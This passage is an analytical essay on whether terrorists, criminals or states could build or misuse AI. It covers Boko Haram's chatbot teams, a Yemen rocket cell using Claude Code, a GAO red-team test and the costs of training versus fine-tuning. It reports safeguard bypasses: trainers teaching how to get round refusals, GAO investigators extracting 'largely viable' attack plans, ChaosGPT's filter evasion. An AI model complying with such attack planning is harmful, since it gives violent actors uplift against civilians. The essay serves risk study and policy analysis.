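# Could Terrorists or Dictators Build Malicious AI? The Evidence, and the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons and the Internet

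## Why some people are expected to build harmful AI on purpose

A malicious artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that someone has built or altered to serve a harmful aim. AI safety researchers have warned for more than a decade that terrorists, criminals and governments will make such systems. They begin by observing that AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs, and the internet carries both medical advice and fraud. If AI resembles these, everyone who pays for useful AI also unintentionally pays for part of what a terrorist or dictator would need.

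How large a part depends on what "building" an AI system involves, and that differs enormously from case to case.

### Models, weights and three routes to harm

A system such as ChatGPT runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs it over huge quantities of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each batch until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Training takes a great deal of compute, which means both the computing work and the chips that do it. The work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

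Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, on a small set of examples, to change how it behaves. One use is to make a model refuse harmful requests. This training and the filters on a model's inputs and outputs are its safeguards. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and change the resulting open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, points out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it without anyone monitoring them.

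Someone with a harmful aim has three routes. The cheapest is to use an existing model as it is, as when a fraudster asks a chatbot to draft a letter from a bank. The second is to alter an existing model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 adjusted a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, none of which were made. The third route is to train a model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general-purpose system.

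Some cases fall between using a model and altering it. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT got round the model's filters and turned it into an agent, a program that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a goal. Its goals included "destroy humanity" and "attain immortality". GPT-4's weights had not changed, but somebody had built a system with a harmful aim. ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets. It could not plan far ahead or break into computers, and it achieved none of its goals.

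### Malice and fault

Much of the literature on AI safety concerns a different danger, that a system will do harm its builders did not intend. They may leave a bug in the code, or train the model towards a goal that turns out to differ from what they wanted. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguished deliberate from unintended harm in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). His table lists four causes of danger: purpose, mistake, the environment, and changes that a system makes to itself. Each can act before or after deployment, when people start to use the system, so the table has eight cells.

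The cells on malice in Yampolskiy's table describe fairly ordinary acts. Before deployment, a military may order a cyberweapon, somebody may feed the system bad data, or a programmer, a tester or "even [a] janitor" with access may sabotage the code. After deployment, a hacker may reverse a single sign in the formula that scores the system's results, so that software meant to reduce the number of cancer cases works to increase it. The table is broad, and its other cells include cosmic rays that flip a bit in memory and an AI received by radio from another civilisation.

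He concluded that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a designer who wants a dangerous system can deliberately build in every flaw that others introduce by accident. He also noted that sceptics often describe the feared behaviour as a side effect that may never appear in a finished product, and that this objection doesn't apply when the engineers wanted the behaviour.

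The point about sceptics seems right. The claim about the worst kind of AI is weaker than it appears, because it compares what malicious and careless designers could make in principle, without considering how capable each is. A careless company with hundreds of millions of dollars may well produce something more dangerous than a malicious group with a few rented chips. Malice widens the choice of designs but doesn't provide money or talent, so the would-be builder has to rely on what other people have already paid for.

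### The argument and its premises

Written out in steps, the case for expecting malicious AI runs as follows.

1. Demand for useful AI pays for chips, skilled people and published methods.
2. These lower the cost of using, altering or training AI for everyone, including people who paid for none of it.
3. Some people have aims that involve serious harm to others.
4. So some of those people will build harmful AI systems.

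Most of this was already in print in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. The newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he feared the power this would give "extreme individuals". He also argued that governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the newer technologies for profit and there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

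A quarter of a century later, there is strong evidence for the premise about demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives and that investment in the infrastructure behind it amounts to hundreds of billions of dollars.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the fullest early treatment of whether AI makes attacks cheaper. The report, which came out of a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford and had 26 authors, including Yampolskiy, argued that AI would lower the cost of attacks that had required human labour and expertise, and so let more people carry them out. Its main example was spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a friend or colleague of a particular victim. Doing this well takes hours of skilled research for each target. Software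 that does the research and writes the message removes most of that work, and the attacker no longer needs to speak the victim's language.

According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, methods and software spread quickly. Other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks, and many papers came with the code attached. Hardware cost more to obtain, but a civilian market can make it cheap enough for attackers. The paper gives the example of cheap hobby drones, which had recently allowed the Islamic State to launch attacks from the air. Manufacturers had made the drones for hobbyists, and the group added explosives, so AI had little to do with the attacks.

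For AI, the premise about cost therefore holds much better for some of the three routes than for others. Using an existing model is already cheap. Altering one becomes cheap once a capable open-weight model exists, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts such models only 3 to 12 months behind the best. Training a leading model from scratch remains out of reach for nearly everyone. Joy's picture of knowledge without large facilities fits a finished file of weights fairly well, but it describes the training very poorly, since few industrial projects need bigger facilities.

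Some people do want to cause serious harm. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway with poison gas, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Cyberattacks are a more common kind of harm, and criminals already use AI in them. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, underground marketplaces sell criminals ready-made AI tools that require less skill.

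People who argue about this conclusion often interpret it differently. Some take it to mean that someone will build an AI system for a harmful purpose, which already happened in 2023 with ChaosGPT. Others take it to mean that someone will cause a catastrophe by doing so, and the four steps fall well short of showing that. For a catastrophe to happen, the person with the motive must also have the ability, or get it from AI. AI must also help that person more than the other means available, a difference researchers call uplift. Someone who wants to kill a few people can usually find a simpler weapon than a language model. Finally, the plan must work in the physical world, where someone has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and avoid the police.

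Experts worry most about AI helping people build biological weapons, and they have grown more alarmed about this, but the evidence is still thin. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, warning that improving AI lowers the expertise needed for biological misuse. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. Their uncertainty does not show that the models would help, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still hard to tell how far material obstacles hold people back.

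Brown and Duguid (2001) raised an older objection to this whole style of reasoning. In *Don't Count Society Out*, they replied to Joy that he had predicted the future from the technology alone. They recalled a Caltech physicist, R. M. Langer, who in 1940 promised uranium-powered homes and cars, and the experts who as late as 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. Only about 100 were operating by then, because the forecast had left out technical problems, cost, protest, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers. Brown and Duguid argued that Joy found nothing to restrain the dangers because he looked only at the technology and the consciences of individual scientists, and overlooked how courts, governments and markets continue to shape what people do with an invention. They did not claim that the dangers were imaginary.

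This is a good objection to the step from "can" to "will", and the record since 2000 partly supports it. Joy thought it quite likely that nanotechnology would produce self-copying "assemblers" within 20 years, and it has not. But the record also counts against his critics, who cited the processing of ordinary language by computers as something that was always about to arrive, because computers can now do it. Brown and Duguid give a reason to study what holds technologies back, but they don't show that anything will hold AI back.

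### One success among many actors

If each would-be attacker is likely to fail, the case for worry depends on how many there are. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven groups that might try to build a "malevolent AI": militaries, governments, corporations, villains who want to take over the world, hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people who want to die by AI, psychopaths who want fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky and want to prove themselves right, and AI safety researchers who build something dangerous to keep their funding.

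Three of the eleven groups on the list have large budgets, but most of the others could hardly build a sophisticated system of their own unless somebody else had done the expensive part. The deniers and the crooked researchers may not want to hurt anybody. Pistono and Yampolskiy called it important to understand how common such attempts would be, but they gave no estimate for any group. They recognized that openness affects the answer and admitted they were torn about it. Closed software makes a malicious project easier to hide, but open code might let people with little technical skill convert a safe AI into a malevolent one, and they did not know what would prevent that.

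Hendrycks and colleagues, who work on AI risk at the Center for AI Safety, argued that when many people have a powerful technology, it takes only one of them to cause great damage. They claimed that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skill and equipment to create one. They gave an estimate of 30,000 such people and expected AI assistants to increase both that number and the risk by orders of magnitude.

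The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that *n* people are each able and willing to attempt a catastrophic attack, and that each has a probability *p* of succeeding in a given year. One of them fails with probability 1 − *p*. If their fortunes are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

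If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a yearly chance of about 10 per cent with 1,000 actors and about 63 per cent with 10,000. Almost every attempt fails in both cases. The table shows how the yearly chance changes when *p* also varies.

| Actors (*n*) | *p* = 1 in 1,000,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
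| 100,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the product of *n* and *p* is small, the chance is roughly equal to that product, so Hendrycks and colleagues can describe the relationship as proportional. As the product grows, the chance rises more slowly and approaches certainty.

Nobody knows *n* or *p*. The results in the table range from one in a thousand to near certainty, and a reader can get any answer in that range by choosing inputs that all sound modest. The formula shows that a small chance per person does not by itself make the overall risk small, but it cannot be used to determine how worried anyone should be.

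The record so far narrows the range of plausible estimates a little. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, reports that widespread catastrophic misuse of such models has yet to occur, but it goes too far in saying that this "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". If the yearly chance had been 63 per cent, the probability of three years in a row without such misuse would have been about 5 per cent, so the record counts heavily against the highest estimates in the table. At 10 per cent a year, that probability is about 73 per cent, so the same record tells us almost nothing. Years without catastrophic misuse of weaker models also tell us little about the risk from stronger ones.

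The assumption that attackers' chances are independent is also weak. Would-be attackers use the same few models, read the same papers and run into the same obstacles. Suppose 10,000 of them all depend on one unsolved technical step, which has a 1 in 10 chance of being feasible this year. If it is feasible, each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success; if it isn't, none can succeed. The average chance per attacker is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one success drops from 63 per cent to 10 per cent. If the step is feasible, however, we should expect about ten successes instead of one. Actors can also raise one another's chances. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a well-meaning research team that publishes a biological model because it alone judges that the benefits exceed the risks. Publication raises *p* for everyone, and nobody can take the model back.

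I think the strongest objection, ahead of any dispute over independence, is that the same person seldom has both the skill and the motive to build harmful AI.

If each of the 30,000 people in the estimate above had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of deliberately starting a pandemic, there would be three such pandemics a year on average. There is no known case, so *p* for that group must be far lower. Most people who can make a virus have spent a decade in training, and they have careers and colleagues to lose.

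The reply is that AI would add a different kind of attacker. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued this in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted at length. He wrote that most individual attackers are disturbed and unskilled, and that they might gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier. He thought attacks were unlikely the moment they became widely possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major one when the chances were "added up across millions of people and a few years." This is the many-actors calculation without the numbers. Amodei does identify what matters most, which is whether AI can replace the years of training that have so far kept most people who want to commit mass murder from gaining the skills to do it.

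*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI may also make people more willing to attack, because an attacker who works through a machine can remain anonymous and does not have to look at the victim. Its evidence is indirect. Military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, so a system that removed the need to watch might also remove a restraint. This is plausible, but it is a guess about psychology, and nobody has measured how much it would increase *n*.

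### Who decides what is malicious

Counting malicious builders also requires some agreement on who they are. Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they judged harm from the victim's point of view. That definition works for fraud but less well for a war, in which each side intends to compromise the other's security, or for a police force that uses face recognition to find a murderer who is trying to hide.

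Yampolskiy faced the same problem. He observed that an AI the Islamic State designed to enforce its version of Sharia law might work exactly as intended, yet people in the West would call it malevolent. People in the Islamic State might say the same of a Western AI designed to enforce liberal democracy. He classified this example as a mistake, on the grounds that the product fails to win universal acceptance, although nobody in the example has made a mistake. At the end of the paper he acknowledged that distinguishing a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective weapon had become an important problem for the field, but he did not solve it.

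Part of the difficulty goes away if we separate whether a builder meant the system to injure, coerce or kill people from whether the injury was justified. The first is a question of fact, which documents or the design itself can often answer. The second is a moral and political question, on which the builder and the victim will rarely agree. Both are easy to answer for a cult that wants to poison commuters. But an army's targeting software or a government's surveillance system may be plainly harmful to the people it targets and still have defenders who call it lawful and necessary.

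Yampolskiy thought very little could be done about malevolent AI until creating it on purpose was recognised as a crime. Governments would have to pass that law, but militaries and governments are at the top of the list of likely builders that he and Pistono published a year later.

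## Armed groups that use commercial AI: Boko Haram and a weapons cell in Yemen

Boko Haram is clearly a malicious actor. The jihadist movement emerged in Nigeria in the early 2000s, and the conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. It has no AI laboratory and few technical experts, so it depends on AI products made by others.

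On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich, who works on international security at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study of how Boko Haram uses commercial chatbots. The title quotes a former commander. Most earlier public evidence about jihadists and AI was about propaganda, which researchers can find online, and the prevailing view was that these groups were adopting AI slowly. Juelich told AFP, in an interview carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought".

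### What 27 former members described

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from both factions, the Islamic State-aligned Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS. Former fighters seldom talk to researchers about such things. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich credited her access to almost a decade of work on the case and a lot of trust building. She did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, as she wrote in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, and they cover events from 2023 to about the middle of 2025.

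The accounts were harder to check than to collect. The interviewer met each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to see whether their stories changed. Former members of both rival factions also described specialist AI teams and outside training, which they said had come through different contacts. That agreement is some evidence for the accounts, though physical evidence such as a captured laptop would be stronger.

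The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, all made for the general public. According to ASIS, former commanders said each faction had set up teams of five to 20 people to run these tools. The teams put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other users, and managed the accounts and the paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up the ranks. In the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said this was because the group relies heavily on coercion and does not trust its foot soldiers, whose access to phones and the internet it also restricts.

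Much of the expertise came from abroad. Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had run repeated training sessions in the group's camps between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, taught commanders how to write requests and get round refusals, and stayed in touch afterwards to help. According to ASIS, Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its provinces. This is a reasonable guess, but the 27 interviewees could speak only about their own factions.

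Most of the uses interviewees described were practical, and many were mundane. Boko Haram seizes much of its equipment from soldiers and military bases, and its fighters often don't recognise the weapons they have taken. Commanders used to ask contacts in the wider network and wait for a reply or a trainer. Now they ask a chatbot how to operate and repair the weapons. Interviewees also described help with logistics, avoiding detection and reviewing attacks that had gone wrong. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

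A military manual would have contained the same advice about small units. But if the fighter's account is accurate, the advice may have helped the group more than any weapon, because somebody in the camp could now ask for it and get an answer that fitted the situation.

Interviewees said that chatbots had also helped the group make more powerful explosive devices and adapt drones as weapons. But the chatbots made mistakes, and members complained that they still had to use their own brains. Some people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly.

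The Nigerian military had dug trenches around its bases and towns, and ISWAP wanted its fighters to jump them on motorcycles. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the faction used AI to copy jumps from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich counts this as an obstacle that AI helped the group to overcome, which may be so. But the group also accepted more than two deaths for every successful rider, and commanders willing to do that could perhaps have managed with the film alone.

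### How far to trust the accounts

The interviewees were recalling events from months or years earlier, and people tend to remember things in a neater order than they happened. A group that tried a chatbot, a website and a foreign trainer in the same month may later credit whichever seemed most impressive.

Some witnesses also had reasons to exaggerate. A former commander may want to seem important, and a man who helped to make bombs may prefer to say that AI showed him how. People who know that a researcher has come to ask about AI may overstate its role. Access to the chatbots was also restricted, so a witness who never belonged to one of the teams may have known of their advice only second-hand. Juelich had no chat logs or operational records to check these accounts against.

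She also had no way of observing what Boko Haram would have achieved without AI. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks the group could not otherwise have carried out. But a sentence that ASIS quotes from the report credits several AI-assisted improvements together with having "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". HSToday's more cautious account fits the evidence better. In the drone case, the group had already experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received help from foreigners. Interviewees said that specific answers from AI finally made the difference, but whatever the group tried last before succeeding would have looked decisive.

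These weaknesses cast much more doubt on how much Boko Haram benefited from commercial chatbots than on whether it used them. Members of two rival factions both described teams, subscriptions and rules about who may ask questions, and a motive to exaggerate does not easily explain that agreement. It is hard to doubt that the group's use was organised, but nobody can say how many more people it killed as a result.

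Interviewees described refusals and account suspensions as manageable. The companies replied that their models' safety measures had improved significantly since 2024, when most of the use Juelich documented took place. ASIS calls that debatable and cites tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which models refused only 57 per cent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

### The weapons cell in Yemen

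Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes misuse of the company's Claude models that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons. Three of the actors were in China, two were in Russia, and the sixth, which Anthropic labels GTG-87001, was a cell in northern Yemen.

The cell had three programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at very high speed towards its target. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service.

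According to Anthropic, the cell used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role. One wrote code for steering and stabilising the rocket, another did research, and a third reviewed the first copy's code. The cell also used Claude to run flight simulations. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through.

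The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members returned to Claude to try to work out why.

Anthropic detected the cell through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It banned the cell's accounts and passed information to governments and other companies. By then the members had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so they kept part of what they had gained.

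Anthropic does not say which organisation the cell belonged to. Juelich attributes the work to the Houthis, writing in passing in her article for Homeland Security Newswire that "the Houthis used Claude Code" for a rocket's guidance software. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen and has fired missiles at Israel, are the obvious candidates, but the cell's location does not prove that it was theirs.

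The evidence for the rest comes from Anthropic itself. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes of this kind from public sources and recovered hardware, which other experts can examine. Here the evidence is activity on the company's accounts, and Anthropic acknowledges that it saw only part of the programme. The company benefits from a story about rocket engineers who depend on Claude, because it makes the product look powerful and its maker vigilant. But Anthropic also admits that the model's safeguards let part of a missile programme through, which gives some reason to believe the account. It chose its cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show how common such work is.

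It is also unclear how much Claude helped the cell in Yemen. Anthropic says the actors in its weapons development cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. The cell therefore needed programmers more than knowledge of rockets, and Claude seems to have supplied a good deal of programming. We don't know whether the code was any good. The only known test of the whole rocket went badly, and Anthropic does not say whether the software was the cause.

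### Four chatbots and a government auditor

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as would-be attackers and tested four chatbots without telling the companies. The GAO published the results on 18 November 2026 in its report *Artificial Intelligence*. The test is relevant to the companies' reply to Juelich because it used later models than Boko Haram did.

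The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to help plan a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms. The investigators got past them every time and had usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld its methods and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

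It judged the plans "largely viable". Kevin Walsh of the GAO said that outside experts had reviewed the results and confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* also mentions errors in the plans, such as inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers, and a proposed date that did not match the intended event.

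The investigators put these plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. The GAO concluded that malicious actors with these plans "could have caused grave harm to the security and economy of the country", though it accepted that success would depend on circumstances beyond the information in the answers. The test stopped at planning, so it did not show that the plans could have caused such harm.

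Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators anything that an ordinary internet search would not, which is the most important question about uplift. To find out, the GAO could have given one group of people a chatbot and another group only a search engine, then had experts compare the plans without knowing which group wrote each one. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also agreed that the tests were too few for statistical significance and captured a single point in time.

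OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody has independently checked that result. The GAO showed that in spring 2026, persistent users could get past the safeguards of four leading chatbots in less than a day. The companies' monitoring also looks weak, since only one suspended an investigator's account, and it did so after the testing had ended.

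### Cumulative or revolutionary

Many terrorism analysts expect AI to change terrorism gradually. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will take up AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. It also predicts that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms instead of developing their own advanced systems.

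*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, places AI in a series of technologies that altered terrorism. The growth of commercial aviation in the 1960s gave terrorists spectacular targets, and television let them show the attacks to the world. From the 1990s, digital technology allowed loose networks to reach across the globe. Each time, terrorists used what an industry had built for its customers, and the effects on terrorism were large.

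In a discussion with Byman and colleagues, Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, gave rough figures for the gradual view: improvements of 5 or 10 per cent, perhaps 20, in some activities of some organisations. These are her impressions, and nobody has measured them. She had recently returned from Somalia, where the jihadist group al-Shabaab seemed to be behind Boko Haram in using AI. American air strikes had made the group wary of phones and the internet, and it was already busy learning from the Houthis how to use drones. So far, AI has helped the government more than the insurgents in Mogadishu, where the government was using it to watch vehicles and had made car bombs much harder to deliver.

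Juelich agreed that most of the gains so far were in efficiency, but she thought that small gains could help a group solve a problem it previously couldn't. She also objected to the usual standard for novelty, because a weapon already used elsewhere can still be new to a particular group. Armed drones were new to ISWAP, for example, and chemical weapons would be new to almost any terrorist group even though they are a century old.

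I think Juelich has the stronger argument, because an average improvement is a poor measure of the risk from an attack that depends on one missing step. If a group can already carry out every step, becoming 10 per cent better at each makes it 10 per cent more dangerous. But if a chatbot supplies the one essential skill a group lacked, the group goes from no capability to some, and the average hides that change. This is still an argument about what could happen. Juelich's closest example is the drone story, and there are doubts about how much credit AI deserves for it.

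The evidence on mass-casualty weapons is even thinner. Some interviewees told Juelich that the group had considered them, and that its leaders had discussed biological weapons but thought them out of reach. The group's known use of AI remains conventional. Bacon doubted that groups like al-Shabaab wanted such weapons. She worried more about the rare organisation that has both the intent and some scientific ability, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

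CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses of AI, while Juelich thinks propaganda gets too much attention because it is the part researchers can see. Practical questions, such as how to fix a broken machine gun, aren't posted on public channels. Her explanation is persuasive, so a lack of reported cases elsewhere is poor evidence that other groups have held back. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites other evidence of operational use. The analysts Broekaert and Webber found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025.

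### Using a model and building one

CSIS's prediction about commercial products has held up well in both cases. Members of Boko Haram's "AI units" are experienced users of commercial AI, not developers. They ask questions, pay for subscriptions and teach colleagues. Former members told Juelich that a shortage of people with technical skills was the main thing holding them back. The group needs foreign instructors to teach it how to question a chatbot, so it is a long way from fine-tuning a model, let alone training one. It also has little reason to try while a subscription costs so little.

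The Yemen cell went further than Boko Haram and built software for a rocket. It organised several copies of Claude around a harmful goal without changing the underlying model, an approach that resembles ChaosGPT's. On the published evidence, the cell did not make a malicious AI system, just as an engineer who designs a missile on a commercial computer has not made a malicious computer. The two cases support the claim that demand for useful AI puts it within reach of people who mean harm, but not the further claim that such people will make harmful models of their own.

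The difference matters because a group that depends on a company's servers can lose its access. The company can refuse requests, close accounts and tell the authorities, as Anthropic did in Yemen, though rather late. Open-weight models remove that control, and Juelich told Byman and colleagues that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable open-weight models are freely available. In one of the Chinese cases Anthropic describes, the actor was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

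The Anthropic report does describe people building malicious AI themselves, though they were not an armed group. A team in Russia used Claude Code to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic judged them to be freelancers and could not verify their claims of government funding. The team rented computing power and used combat footage from Ukraine to train an image classifier, a small model that sorts what a camera sees into categories, including "enemy" and "friendly". The team designed the drones to choose and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. It had tested parts of the system on real hardware, and had got that far without a data centre or a leading model of its own.

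## Altering or training a model to do harm

The Russian team could train its own image classifier because a classifier is a small model built for a single task. General-purpose language models are far larger. Training one from scratch costs at least millions of dollars, but altering one that a company has already published can cost only a few dollars.

### What the two routes cost

Researchers estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple rule:

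training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the weight should change takes about four more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has applied the rule to GLM-4, a Chinese model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The developer did not publish the number of parameters, but a guess of 200 billion gives 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

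By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers use for training, can in theory do almost 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> in a real run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that speed, training takes 4.4 million chip-hours, or about three months on 2,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $9 million.

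The table sets that run beside a much larger one and beside fine-tuning the same 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens.

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3 | $6 | $13 |
| Training that model from scratch | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.4 million | $9 million | $20 million |
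| Training a model at the largest scale | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 350 million | $700 million | $1.6 billion |

Renting an H100 cost roughly $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. One provider, Nebius, set its on-demand price at $4.50 from 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported. These increases complicate the claim that demand for useful AI lowers the cost of harmful AI. Over a few years demand pays for more and better chips, but over a few months it also raises rents for everyone, including would-be malicious developers.

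The two larger runs are close in size to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, though it marks the Grok figure as speculative. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi also scores far above the original GPT-4, which used about four times as much compute. So $9 million buys a much better model than it did three years ago, and training a model of any given ability is quickly getting cheaper, even though the leading models cost more and more to train.

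These sums cover only the chip rental for one successful run. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also assumed $2 per chip-hour when it estimated in 2024 that the final training of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, and it said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Failed runs cost as much per hour as successful ones. Somebody must also collect and clean trillions of tokens of text, and people who can keep 2,000 chips working together for three months earn high salaries. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing the leading models it examined. A secret project would also have to hire such people without telling them what they were working on, or find enough who were willing to do the work anyway. Governments also restrict sales of the best chips.

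Fine-tuning a published model avoids nearly all the work and expense of training one from scratch, because it builds on the developer's staff, data and failed runs for free. One competent person can write or gather the examples and check the result. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 million times as much compute as fine-tuning the same model on 10 million.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

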